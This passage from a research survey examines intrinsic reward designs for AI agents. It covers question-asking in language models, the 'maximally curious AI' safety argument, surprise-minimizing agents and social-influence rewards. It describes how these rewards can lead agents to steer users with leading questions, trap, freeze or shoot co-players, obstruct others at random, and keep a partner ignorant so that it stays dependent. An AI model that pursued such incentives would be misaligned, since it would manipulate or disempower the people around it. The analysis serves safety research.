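Only the reward in the top row penalizes confident mistakes. It also requires knowing the user's true type, which is easy with a simulated user and usually impossible with a real one. The divergence in the third row is the same quantity that Houthooft and colleagues used for exploration. For an ideal reasoner, the expected total divergence can't exceed its initial uncertainty, but a fallible classifier can accumulate more as its predictions swing back and forth during a conversation that teaches it nothing. The bottom row rewards long conversations for their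 length alone.

### Training a model to ask

Most language models instead ask too few questions. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, removed information from complete requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant. For example, a request for a Japanese restaurant for a business dinner, with a location, a budget and a private room, became "Palo Alto Japanese food". Seven models asked a question in response to fewer than 11% of the shortened requests. Two human judges who saw the original requests thought a question was warranted in at least 96% of the cases they checked.

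The researchers then trained models to recover the missing items. Another language model proposed several questions at each point in a conversation, and a simulated user answered them. Each question received the score

R = α · min(number of new items, δ) + Q

where α sets the weight of the immediate gain and δ caps it. Q is the average value of the conversations that could follow. The value of a conversation is the quality of the final answer minus a charge, λ, for each turn. A question that uncovers nothing earns no immediate gain and loses λ relative to the average prospects at that point.

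Before training, one of the models, Qwen3.5-27B, asked a question on 1.6% of the requests with an unclear goal and on 2.0% of those that also lacked details. After training, it asked on 88.4% and 91.2%. Its score for how well its answers covered the user's needs, out of 1, also rose from 0.49 to 0.64 on the first group and from 0.38 to 0.67 on the second.

Zhang and colleagues checked for excessive questioning by giving the trained model complete requests. It asked a question on 5.2% of them, compared with 42.8% for the untrained model when only prompted to ask questions where necessary. That is a good result for restraint, but the test measures how often the model asks questions, not what it asks about.

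### Intrusive questions and people who are easy to classify

A penalty for each question discourages pointless questions, but it can make an intrusive question more attractive. In the example with four types, suppose the assistant can ask either one intrusive question worth 2 bits or two mild ones worth 1 bit each. With a penalty of 0.25 per question, the intrusive question scores 1.75 and the two mild ones score 1.5 together. If a cap also limits the reward to 1 bit per question, the intrusive question scores only 0.75, while the mild ones still score 1.5.

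Zhang and colleagues' cap works this way only in part, because it limits the immediate gain but not Q, which still favors getting everything in fewer turns. They introduced it for a different reason, to stop a single productive question from dominating the comparison with the others. A more direct protection is that the reward counts only items on a list drawn from the user's original request, so asking about someone's marriage earns nothing when the request was about restaurants.

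The list doesn't block sensitive questions that the task calls for. In one sample conversation, about a comparison of drugs, the model asks about the symptom and who will take the medicine. The list is used only in training, so the model's restraint outside training depends on how well what it learned carries over. The researchers acknowledge that developers could use the method to collect unnecessary personal information. They recommend limiting what a model may ask for, auditing questions on sensitive subjects and giving users a clear way to decline.

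They haven't tested how people respond to intrusion. Their simulated user answers any question that matches a missing item and can't take offense or refuse. Refusals would also affect the incentive, since a question that drives the user away recovers no information. A reward based on user types, like the one Wan and colleagues used, has no list of permitted subjects, so restraint has to come from the rest of the training.

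An assistant can reduce its uncertainty about someone by learning what they want, or by steering them toward an answer that is easy to classify. If a user is torn between swimming and weight training, an open question may produce a long, ambivalent reply that barely changes the assistant's belief. "You sound like a weights person, am I right?" may produce a "yes", in which case a reward for lower entropy would favor the leading question. A reward for the probability the assistant assigns to the user's true type would not favor it, provided that the type was settled beforehand and the designer knows it. If the designer instead treats the user's final choice as the truth, a successful nudge makes the assistant's guess correct.

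In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a model couldn't gain reward by steering users' preferences, because each simulated user answered from a fixed set of needs. For the same reason, the experiments couldn't test whether a model would steer a person whose preferences were still forming. The researchers note that real preferences may emerge or change during a conversation and that their benchmark doesn't capture this. Exercise Recommendation also used predefined profiles, so its success rate measures how well the model recovers a given answer and can't show what happens to someone who starts without one.

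### The argument for a "maximally curious" AI

Elon Musk has proposed that curiosity could make a very powerful AI safe. In April 2023, he said that an AI interested in the universe would be unlikely to eradicate humans, who are an interesting part of it, just as humans would not exterminate chimpanzees (The Decoder, 2023). When he launched his company xAI that July, he described the aim as an AI with "the overarching purpose of just trying to understand the universe" (Fortune, 2023). According to a later Fortune article (2023), he expected such a system to be "pro-humanity" because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity."

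Musk still held the view in February 2026, when he gave a fuller version on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe must want intelligence to continue, and that it would want to see where humanity goes. He said that getting rid of people would free up only enough material to increase the number of robots slightly, and would destroy the information that people hold. He added that "these things are only probabilities", and that trying was better than not trying.

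The argument holds only if the AI ends up with curiosity as its goal, people are worth more to it as a subject of study than whatever could replace them, and the best way to study people is good for them.

The blogger Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) disputes all three. On the goal itself, Alexander points out that reinforcement learning rewards behavior that looks curious, and many different goals could produce that behavior in training. One of his examples is an AI that measures interest by complexity and so comes to prefer random noise to people. An AI that maximized information gain about lasting features of the world would get no reward from noise, so this failure is avoidable in theory, but it is uncertain whether training would instill that formula rather than a similar one.

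Alexander also expects the AI to lose interest once it has studied human flourishing long enough to know the results. This is the ceiling H(Θ) again. Musk can reasonably reply that humanity isn't a fixed Θ, because people keep inventing things and changing their habits. They could therefore keep supplying information, much like the co-player who has a new habit every morning.

But being more interesting than dead matter is a very low standard. When the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether people are really the most interesting collection of atoms, Musk said that "we're more interesting than rocks". Patel replied that the relevant comparison is with whatever else an AI could turn people into. Musk answered that variety matters as well as quantity, and that an AI would give up little by sparing humanity. That is a fair argument for keeping some people, but it doesn't settle how many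 or under what conditions. An AI that could get most of the same information from simulations might not need people at all.

The last requirement does the most damage. Alexander observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually fare badly. An AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. This is a plausible reading of the objective because, as the blocked co-player shows, some facts about an agent come to light only when someone interferes with it. An AI that maximized information would choose between watching and interfering by how many bits each supplied, and it would consider the subject's suffering only if that affected the data.

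Chimpanzees are also weak evidence that curiosity about others leads to protecting them. When Patel remarked that humans try to understand the universe but aren't expanding chimpanzees' territory, Musk pointed to the protected zones people have set aside for them. But people have also kept chimpanzees in laboratories, in large part out of curiosity, so concern for the animals, not curiosity, explains the difference between the two.

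*Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes curiosity that serves some other goal from a love of knowledge for its own sake, such as a child's love of dinosaurs. Neither kind includes concern for people themselves. How an agent with the first kind treats people depends on the goal its curiosity serves, and an agent with the second kind values people only as far as there is something to find out about them.

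Musk seems to leave room for a value separate from curiosity. On the podcast he said he would tell Grok, xAI's language model, not to forget to "expand human consciousness". If Grok followed that instruction, people would have some protection even after it lost interest in them. But the protection would come from the instruction, which an AI with no curiosity could follow just as well.

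## Rewards for making the world predictable: stabilizing, confining or avoiding a co-player

A surprise-minimizing agent loses reward whenever a co-player does something unfamiliar, so it gains by making the co-player more predictable or by staying away from it.

### How SMiRL computes its reward

Berseth and colleagues illustrate SMiRL, their surprise-minimizing method, with a robot outdoors in changeable weather. Building a shelter exposes the robot to unfamiliar states for a while, but conditions inside then hardly vary. Each step of an episode runs as follows:

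1. The agent fits a probability distribution, p̂, to the states it has visited since the episode began. In simple cases the parameters of this distribution, θ, are an average and a spread for each number that describes the state.
2. The policy chooses an action on the basis of the current state, θ, and the number of steps so far, t.
3. The environment moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives the reward log p̂(s′).
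4. The agent adds s′ to its history, and the cycle repeats.

The policy needs θ and the step count t because the same state can earn different rewards at different times. In Tetris, a nearly full board is very surprising if the board has been almost empty for fifty steps, but not if it has been full. Access to θ also lets the agent plan how its actions will change its expectations. The step count indicates how much one more observation will shift those expectations, since the state at step t makes up 1/t of the history.

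On average, surprise under p̂ can't be lower than the true entropy of the states, and it equals that entropy when p̂ is accurate:

−Σ E[log p̂(s_t)] ≥ Σ H(s_t)

By reducing its measured surprise, the agent therefore pushes down an upper limit on how varied its states can be.

SMiRL learned to play Tetris almost perfectly without any reward for clearing rows, because cleared boards resemble one another. In two Doom scenarios, it learned to dodge enemies' fireballs. In a maze with pursuers, the most predictable place was a room they could not enter. Searching for the doors, which changed position between episodes, increased the agent's surprise at first, and it needed an added novelty bonus to discover that the search was worthwhile. The agent reduced its surprise by escaping the pursuers, without restricting their movement.

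### Three ways to save two bits

Suppose a co-player moves at each step to one of four cells, chosen uniformly at random. Once the agent estimates the probability of each cell as ¼, the co-player's position produces −log₂ ¼ = 2 bits of surprise per step. If the agent walls the co-player into one cell, this surprise eventually falls to zero.

The agent can also avoid those bits of surprise by cooperating, for instance by putting something the co-player wants in one cell so that the co-player settles there. If the agent's reward depends only on what it sees, it can instead look away. The table gives the long-run surprise in each case and the co-player's empowerment over its own next position.

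| Situation | Agent's surprise per step (bits) | Co-player's empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Co-player moves at random, in view | 2 | 2 |
| Co-player walks a fixed circuit of the four cells, in view | 2 | 2 |
| Agent walls it into one cell | 0 | 0 |
| Co-player chooses to stay in one cell | 0 | 2 |
| Co-player chooses that cell nine times in ten, otherwise one of the other three at random | 0.63 | 2 |
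| Agent looks at a blank wall instead | 0 | 2 |

The reward is the same whether the co-player is trapped or content to stay. The fixed circuit shows that predictable movement isn't enough for SMiRL, which rewards repeating the same state. An observer could forecast every step of the circuit, but p̂ records only how often each state occurs, so the co-player's movement still reduces the reward by 2 bits per step. The agent therefore has a reason to stop even a perfectly predictable co-player from moving.

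The best method depends on how much surprise the agent adds by carrying it out. Suppose building the wall takes five steps and adds 2 bits of surprise at each, 10 bits in all. Compared with a co-player that stays voluntarily nine times in ten, the wall saves enough surprise to offset those 10 bits after 16 further steps. Looking away may add no surprise, in which case the agent has no reason to build anything.

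These are long-run figures. Within an episode, p̂ still includes the co-player's earlier movements. If the co-player spent five steps in each cell before the agent walled it in, its first confined step still carries a penalty of 2 bits. The penalty per step falls to 0.68 bits after 20 confined steps and to 0.19 after 100. An agent that confines the co-player at the start avoids these penalties, so the reward favors confining it early.

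### Closing off the option of looking away

Researchers call the last option the dark-room problem, because an agent rewarded for avoiding surprise can sit in an empty room. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) tested SMiRL on two 10-by-10 grids. In a motionless maze, SMiRL almost never reached the exit, whereas random network distillation learned to reach it every time. On the other grid, where butterflies moved at random, SMiRL caught 2.71 per episode. A simulated policy that ignored the butterflies' positions caught 2.45, so SMiRL had barely learned to hunt. Random network distillation caught 3.26.

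*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that switches between minimizing and maximizing surprise, guided by a signal of how well it can control the entropy around it. This gives the agent a reason to act even when little around it is surprising. It could also lead the agent to make one co-player more predictable and another less predictable, depending on which effect it can achieve.

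A different remedy makes the agent keep track of what it can't see. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent outdoors with a goat. When the goat wanders out of view, an agent that scores only what it sees has no reason to look for it. The paper's agent instead learns a model of the world and maintains a belief q about the current state, including things out of view. The longer the goat is out of sight, the less certain that belief becomes. To reduce its uncertainty over the long run, the agent has to find the goat and then fence it in.

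Let q̄ be the average of the agent's beliefs so far in the episode. Rhinehart and colleagues compared several rewards:

- Niche creation, E_q[log q̄], is SMiRL applied to beliefs instead of observations.
- Certainty, −H(q), rewards the agent for knowing the current state, even if that state keeps changing.
- Information gain rewards the agent when an observation makes its belief more certain than the model's forecast.
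- IC2, their main method, uses −KL(q ‖ q̄), which equals niche creation plus a bonus for uncertainty, H(q).

Applied to the co-player in four cells, with beliefs that concern only its position, the formulas give the following rewards per step:

| Reward | Co-player roams, agent has never located it | Co-player roams in view | Agent has kept it in one known cell throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMiRL on observations | 0 | −2 | 0 |
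| Niche creation | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Certainty | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| IC2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Of these rewards, only niche creation makes confining the co-player strictly better than both ignoring it and watching it. In theory, IC2 gives an agent that has never located the co-player as much reward as one that has confined it, because the bonus for uncertainty cancels the penalty. This changes once the agent has seen the co-player, because q̄ is then no longer spread evenly and losing track of the co-player lowers the reward. The researchers included the bonus to encourage exploration, and in their experiments, agents trained with IC2 did not remain ignorant of the co-player.

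They tested the rewards in three environments. One had an empty room next to a room of moving particles, which the agent could stop permanently by "tagging" them. IC2 sought out the particles and stopped them, while SMiRL often hid in the empty room. The information-gain agent found the particles and watched them without interfering, as the table suggests.

In a larger three-dimensional room with a bouncing box, IC2 tended to approach the box and freeze it. An agent rewarded for niche creation plus information gain tended to pin the box against a wall, where it kept bouncing back and forth. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that the remaining movement provided extra information. (An assistant trained to empower its user can also end up freezing a bystander, though for a different reason.)

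The third environment was a Doom arena where monsters closed in on an agent that could only turn and shoot. IC2 usually turned in one direction and reliably shot the monsters it met. The niche-creation agent shot the monsters in sight, then swung its view back and forth over the area it had just cleared so that it would see as few monsters as possible.

These results confirm that the reward can lead an agent to immobilize or remove whatever moves. They can't show whether it would choose confinement over cooperation, because it could not cooperate with the particles, boxes and monsters. Rhinehart and colleagues expect that several robots with niche-based rewards in one place would probably learn to trap or disable one another. They write that such an agent may also learn to trap or destroy living things around it, unless it estimates that cooperating with them would better avoid future uncertainty.

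### Two policies fighting over surprise

Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, dealt with the dark room by giving the surprise minimizer an opponent. Two policies, Explore and Control, take turns operating the same body. Control receives the SMiRL reward for what it observes during its turn. Explore receives the negative of Control's total, so it tries to leave the body where Control will have trouble calming things down:

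max over Explore, min over Control, of −E[Σ log p̂(o_t)]

The sum runs over Control's turn, but in practice it included only the second half of each turn, so that Control could accept some surprise at first to reduce it later.

In one test, the body started in a room full of randomly changing objects, with an open door to a dark room. Control had the first 32 steps, Explore the next 32 and Control the last 32. Control first learned to walk into the dark room. Explore then learned to return to the noisy room and go as far as possible from the door, so that Control could not get back to the dark room in time. Control then learned to shut the door during its first turn, which made it harder for Explore to get out.

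Control, a learning policy rewarded for predictability, restricts the options of Explore, another learning policy. This is a form of disempowerment, but the two policies share a body, so Control also confines itself. An agent with its own body could confine a co-player and remain free.

In grid worlds with four rooms, the pair visited every room during training, and more rooms per episode than SMiRL or random network distillation. It also scored higher than the rival methods in three of four Atari games, although no method had trained on the score. SMiRL did best in the fourth, *Freeway*, where avoiding surprise largely means not being hit by cars. The plotted scores come from the best three of six runs for each method, so they show what each method can achieve more than what it usually achieves.

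They also proved a guarantee about exploration. It assumes that each observation could have come from only one underlying state, which makes the entropy of what the agent observes the sum of two parts:

H(observations) = average randomness within each state + H(states)

An agent that simply maximizes this total again has the television problem. If three rooms are quiet and a fourth has a screen with 10 bits of flicker, the agent maximizes the total by spending 1,024/1,027 of its time, or 99.7%, at the screen. In the two-policy game, Control always returns to a dark room, meaning one of the states with the least random observations. Explore can then increase the total only by varying which dark room Control ends up in, so it spreads the visits over all of them.

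The theorem requires that from every state, Control can reach some dark room with certainty in exactly T steps, and that the way back takes no more than T steps. The game then comes within T steps of every state, though it may not visit every state. This guarantee could fail if Control could shut Explore behind a door that took more than T steps to reopen.

### Keeping a partner's strategy steady

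An agent may also want a steady partner because it is hard to learn from one that keeps changing its behavior. *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (Wang, Shih and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two volleyball players who hesitate over a ball that falls between them. If one deliberately steps back, the other learns to take the ball, and both can concentrate on playing well.

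Their method estimates the partner's strategy in each round, z_j, from what happened in the round before. The agent's total reward combines its task reward with a penalty for any change in that strategy:

R = (1 − β) · R_task − β · d(z_j, z_{j−1})

In most of the tasks, the distance d was 1 if the strategy changed and 0 otherwise. The weight β determines how much task reward the agent will give up to prevent a change. At β = 0.5, the value used in the main experiments, it will give up at most 1 unit, and at β = 0.8 at most 4. In a chasing game with three hiding places, the agent learned to keep its opponent's strategy steady once β reached 0.4, and its task reward was highest when β was between 0.4 and 0.8.

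In that game, the agent tried to get close to an unseen opponent. The opponent moved to the next hiding place if the agent ended a round inside a circle, and otherwise stayed where it was. The agent learned to finish outside the circle, near an opponent that no longer moved. In a driving task, the agent learned to pass a slower car early and on the left, which led the other driver to keep right. Among the methods without an oracle's view of the other driver's intentions, only this one avoided all collisions. In a third task, a robot arm learned to pull back from the table after reaching, which kept the other party from changing its choice of object.

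Wang and colleagues' agent mostly steadied its partners by giving them room or following a convention, not by blocking them. But the researchers had scripted the partners to settle down in response to exactly those actions, and the partners had no rewards of their own to lose. The researchers' condition for stabilizing to be harmless also concerns only the agent, which must be able to do at least as well against the steady strategy as against any other. That condition could hold even if a partner that had been alternating between two necessary jobs dropped one of them.

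Real people's responses to a robot can soon change. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) found that existing methods for influencing people worked in the first few encounters, but that participants then learned to avoid or ignore the robot. A driver who slows down the first time a robot car cuts in may later speed up to prevent it. The paper's own method also models how a person's way of responding will change. In studies with 11 people facing a drone and 20 driving beside a simulated autonomous car, it kept its influence over more than 25 encounters better than earlier methods.

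In a simulated version of the chasing game, the same method trapped the evader at one spot on the circle. An earlier method that modeled the opponent's strategy had failed to do this. The robot was rewarded only for being close to the evader, not for predictability. An agent can therefore hold a co-player in place because a stationary target suits its task. In the highway simulations, the car's task was to slow the other driver down, so succeeding left the driver worse off.

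### Becoming predictable oneself

An agent can also make life more predictable for others by changing its own behavior. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ELIGN*, rewarded each agent for matching its neighbors' expectations. Suppose two teammates have to cover two goals. If one always heads for the goal nearest to it, the other can count on that and take the remaining goal. The reward for agent i is

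r = −(average over neighbors j of ‖o′_i − f_j(o_i, a_i)‖)

where f_j is neighbor j's forecast of what agent i will observe next. In practice, an agent can't look inside its neighbors' models, so it uses its own model and only the part of the scene that it expects the neighbor to see.

ELIGN is meant to shift the burden of predictability to the agent, which gives up actions that its teammates would not expect. Rhinehart and colleagues' particles lost their freedom of movement, while the agent gave up only the time it took to catch them. Wang and colleagues' partners stopped changing their strategies, although the agent sometimes bore some of the burden too, for example by making a detour past a speaker so that the speaker would keep using the same signals.

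The formula only partly achieves this. The forecast f_j takes the agent's action a_i as an input, so the formula measures whether the action's consequences were predictable, not whether anyone expected the action. Much of the remaining forecast error comes from the movements of other agents in view. The agent can reduce that error by keeping away from erratic teammates, which is a version of looking away, or by restricting their movement. The task reward discourages both when the team needs those teammates.

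Ma and colleagues trained teams in six simulated tasks. When three agents had to cover goals, those rewarded for matching their neighbors' expectations scored 141, about the same as teams with no intrinsic reward (139). Agents rewarded for matching only their own forecasts scored 156. When four agents differed in size and speed, the neighbor-based reward did best, with 312 against 284. But with six such agents, a curiosity reward scored higher, with 703 against 639. The researchers suggest that larger mixed teams are harder to forecast, which makes the neighbor-based reward misleading. In a separate test, adding noise to the forecasts also lowered performance.

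In competitive tasks, the researchers reversed the sign, so agents earned reward for being unpredictable to their adversaries. In a game of keeping opponents away from a goal, these agents scored 19.5, compared with 4.6 without the reward. In a chase, the hunted agents lost 2.5 points per episode instead of 4.7, though these margins of error overlap. Here the reward harms the adversaries, because they have to act on worse forecasts.

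## Rewards for changing what co-players do

An agent with an influence reward is rewarded when its actions change a co-player's behavior, whether or not the co-player benefits. A surprise-minimizing agent, by contrast, loses reward when a co-player changes its behavior.

### The social influence reward

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the version that later methods extend. It computes the reward in four steps:

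1. The agent takes action a in situation s, and the co-player's policy gives the probability p(b | a, s) of each response b.
2. The agent simulates the actions ã that it could have taken instead and finds the co-player's response probabilities for each.
3. It averages all these probabilities, weighting each action by how likely the agent was to take it. The result is how the co-player would behave, on average, if it paid no attention to the agent.
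4. The reward is the divergence of the actual response probabilities from this average.

c = KL( p(b | a, s) ‖ Σ over ã of p(ã | s) · p(b | ã, s) )

With several co-players, the agent adds up the divergences. It then learns from a weighted sum of this influence reward and its task reward.

Suppose a co-player can go to an orchard or keep working. It goes to the orchard with 90% probability if it sees the agent move and with 10% probability if it sees the agent stand still. If the agent moves half the time, the co-player goes with 50% probability overall, and the reward for moving is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits.

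| How often the agent moves | Reward for moving (bits) | Reward for standing still (bits) | Average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| One time in ten | 1.79 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Always | 0 | – | 0 |

The average in the last column is the mutual information I(A; B | s) between the agent's action and the co-player's response. An agent that always does the same thing gets nothing, however attentively the co-player watches it. Jaques and colleagues call the reward a social form of empowerment. More exactly, it corresponds to effective empowerment over the co-player's actions. (Transfer empowerment, a related measure, concerns what the co-player senses.)

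### Cleanup and Harvest

The researchers tested the reward in two games for five agents, each of which earned 1 point per apple. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, so greedy picking destroys the supply. Each agent does better in the short run by acting selfishly, but they all do better if they cooperate. Agents could also fire a beam that took 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target.

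In the basic experiment, some agents received the influence reward, and the others could see those agents' upcoming actions before choosing their own. The researchers compared these teams with agents trained by the same algorithm, A3C, on task reward alone, and with agents that could see others' actions but received no influence reward. Seeing the actions helped, but adding the influence reward eventually helped significantly more.

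In two further versions, any agent could influence any other. In one, agents exchanged symbols with no built-in meaning, and the influence reward trained only the choice of symbol. In the other, each agent learned its own model of how the others would respond, so it no longer needed access to their policies.

| Method | Final collective reward, Cleanup | Final collective reward, Harvest |
|---|---|---|
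| A3C without influence reward | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalizes unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

Every influence method beat plain A3C, but none beat the earlier method in both games. The earlier method required agents to see one another's rewards.

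A form of signaling emerged in one Cleanup team, where only one agent had the influence reward. This agent moved only when it was going after an apple, while its teammates also wandered about as they waited for apples. A teammate that couldn't see the apples, such as one cleaning the river, could therefore infer from this agent's movement or stillness whether any had grown.

Collective reward is an imperfect measure of how individual agents fared. Jaques and colleagues discarded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because its failure left more for the others and raised the total. When they weighted the totals by how equally the agents shared them, the influence methods still scored highest. Agents trained directly on collective reward shared it less equally. In Cleanup, every solution they found that scored above 20 left at least one agent without a positive reward.

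### Why an indifferent reward helped

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* points out that the social influence reward does not depend on whether the influence benefits the agent or its targets. The reward could still produce cooperation because the targets were learning to earn apples for themselves. If an agent's movements or messages had contained no useful information, the targets would have had no reason to respond.

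Jaques and colleagues make this argument for messages. Unlike the partner in Belikov's imagined exchange, a listener can ignore a message. Jaques and colleagues found that agents whose actions depended more on messages tended to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. These correlations come from 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, so they may partly reflect runs that went well overall.

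The argument is weaker for the basic experiment. In the best Cleanup configuration, the targets also received the influence reward, which gave them a reason to respond that was unrelated to apples.

Even when listeners care only about their task, their freedom to ignore messages doesn't ensure that the messages are as helpful as they could be. Suppose food worth 10 lies behind one of two doors, and only the agent knows which. The co-player earns 5 on average by guessing. If the agent always points to the correct door, the co-player follows and earns 10, and the agent receives a reward of 1 bit. If the agent points correctly only six times in ten, following still earns 6 on average, so a co-player that maximizes its earnings will keep following and the agent will still receive 1 bit.

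The agent's advice must therefore be better than nothing to earn the reward, but it need not be as good as possible. In practice, a learner may follow an unreliable guide less consistently, which gives the agent some reason to be accurate. Jaques and colleagues note that a speaker who lies repeatedly would lose influence, but that this may not deter lying in one-off encounters.

The agent also benefits from the co-player's ignorance. If the co-player could see behind the doors, it would stop relying on the agent for guidance, and the influence reward would fall to zero. An influence-seeking agent that could block the co-player's view would have a reason to do so. The signals in Cleanup likewise depended on teammates being unable to see the apples.

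### A game in which the same reward favors obstruction

In a simple test by Jaques and colleagues, the influence reward led one agent to help another. One agent was trapped in a box, and the other could either free it or keep eating from an unlimited supply of apples. Agents trained on task reward alone never opened the box, while those with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs. However, locking up a free co-player would also have changed its behavior, and the test gave the free agent no way to do that.

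For example, a co-player might walk to its food each round, taking either a short route worth 10 or a detour worth 4. The agent can stand aside or block the short route, and the co-player sees the agent's choice before setting out.

| What the agent does | Influence reward per round (bits) | Co-player's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Always stands aside | 0 | 10 |
| Blocks one round in ten, at random | 0.47 | 9.4 |
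| Blocks half the rounds, at random | 1 | 7 |
| Always blocks | 0 | 4 |

The agent gets the most reward by blocking at random half the time. Always blocking harms the co-player more but earns nothing, because the co-player's response no longer varies with the agent's choice. As in Cleanup, the co-player responds out of self-interest. Its freedom to ignore the agent doesn't protect it, because the detour is its best option once the agent is in the way.

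A cost for blocking makes the agent do it less often. If each block costs the agent C units of task reward and each bit of influence is worth β units, the agent does best by blocking with probability

q = 1 / (1 + 2^(C/β))

At C = β the agent blocks one round in three, and at C = 3β it blocks one round in nine. The probability of blocking never reaches zero, because an action the agent almost never takes yields a very large influence reward when taken.

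Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence another non-cooperatively, and that the outcome may depend on the environment and the balance between the two rewards. In their version with a learned model of other agents, an agent received influence reward only for co-players in view, which also gave it an incentive to stay near them.

### Changing where a co-player ends up, or how well it does

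An agent can change the results of a co-player's action without changing the action itself, for example by opening a door as the co-player walks toward it. *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared a reward for changing a co-player's transitions with one for changing the co-player's expected reward.

The transition reward, EITI, uses two forecasts of the co-player's next state s₂′. One takes into account both agents' states and actions (s, a), and the other only the co-player's own (s₂, a₂):

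EITI = log₂ [ p(s₂′ | s, a) / p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) ]

The value-based reward, EDTI, multiplies a similar measure of influence by V₂(s′), the future reward that the co-player can expect from the new state:

EDTI = u₂ + γ · [1 − p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s, a)] · V₂(s′)

Here u₂ is the co-player's current curiosity bonus, and γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the agent holds a door open half the time, and the co-player can expect a return of 10 if it gets through but only 2 if it is shut out. EITI is 1 bit for either action. If u₂ is zero and γ is close to 1, EDTI is about 5 for opening the door and 1 for keeping it shut. EDTI, the value-based reward, therefore favors the helpful action, although it still slightly rewards shutting the co-player out.

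In one of the researchers' tasks, two agents had to reach another room through a door that stayed open only while one of them stood on a switch. Agents trained with either method learned to take turns at the switches. Agents trained with the social influence reward combined with curiosity did not solve the task within the same 9,000 training updates.

Another maze had three doors, only one of which led to a reward. After 7,400 updates, EITI still treated all three alike, while EDTI singled out the useful door. EITI did better in tasks where every interaction contributed to the reward, because it didn't depend on the agents first learning accurate values.

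All these tasks were fully cooperative, so improving the co-player's prospects usually helped the agent too. V₂ also includes the co-player's curiosity bonuses, so early in training an agent can earn reward by sending a co-player somewhere merely unfamiliar.

Two recent methods tie the reward for influence to the team's success. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hunter that strongly changes a teammate's route and spoils their chance of catching the prey. Its method uses a learned model to predict how a different action would have changed teammates' positions over several steps. It then multiplies the size of that effect by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the whole team's performance relative to expectations. The method beat earlier ones by an average of 26.9% on simple simulated-particle tasks and 10.1% on *StarCraft* tasks.

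The multiplier is the same for every agent, so an agent that gets in a teammate's way can still be rewarded if the rest of the team does well at that moment. *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, instead multiplies an agent's influence on another driver's action by how much that action helped the team. This removes the reward for pointless interference within the team, but it doesn't protect a driver whose welfare isn't part of the team's value.

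### Leading peers to something new

Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025), in *PIMAEX*, combined influence with curiosity. Agent j's reward for influencing a peer k has three terms:

r_j = α · (influence on k's policy) + β · (influence on k's policy) · (k's reward) + γ · (change in k's expected future reward)

The α term is essentially the social influence reward, and the γ term resembles the value-based reward of Wang and colleagues. The β term is new. Because k's reward includes a novelty bonus, j can earn reward by getting k to visit unfamiliar states.

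One way to measure influence in this formula is to compare how likely the peer's action was with and without the message. Suppose a message raises the probability of an action from 50% to 90%, and the peer takes the action and earns 2. The influence is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85, so with β = 1 the sender receives 1.70. If the peer loses 2 instead, the sender loses 1.70. If the message lowers the probability to 10%, but the peer takes the action anyway and earns 2, the sender loses 4.64. The sender therefore has a reason to give good advice, but it can also gain reward when a peer ignores its advice and fails.

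The researchers tested each term separately with four agents that exchanged messages. An agent could consume an item from its own supply for 1 point, or explore, which earned nothing immediately but could increase production for everyone. Success was guaranteed only if at least two agents explored at once, and each increase required 2,000 successful explorations.

Agents with no curiosity or influence reward got worse as training went on. Adding random network distillation helped, and each influence term increased the total further. The β term produced the highest and most consistent totals, but agents with the α term explored the most within an episode. Agents therefore did not need to share in a peer's novelty reward to explore more.

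With the β term, two agents did most of the exploring while the other two mostly consumed. This division helped the team overall, although the explorers did the work that earned no immediate reward. The evidence is limited to one small task and three training runs per method. Peers could ignore any message, so the experiment couldn't show whether an agent would push a peer into unfamiliar territory against the peer's interests.

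### One agent's influence is another's responsiveness

Whether an agent can influence a co-player depends on how the co-player responds. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* makes this exact with directed information, which measures how much one sequence of events affects another as both unfold:

I(A → O) = Σ over t of I(A₁…A_t ; O_t | O₁…O_{t−1})

I(A → O) adds up, over all steps, what the agent's actions so far reveal about each new observation beyond what earlier observations already revealed. For an agent with a given policy, this quantity is its effective empowerment. The paper defines plasticity as the information flowing the opposite way, from the agent's observations to its actions, written I(O → A). An agent that always does the same thing has zero plasticity. The paper also extends both measures to any stretch of time and defines potential versions by maximizing over possible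 agents or environments.

When two agents, Alice and Bob, observe only each other's actions, the information that flows from Alice's actions to Bob's is both her effective empowerment and his plasticity. If Bob ignores her completely, she has no influence, however capable she is. In the paper's poker example, a player with more chips can make more kinds of bets, so a larger pile gives Alice more potential influence and gives Bob more that he could respond to.

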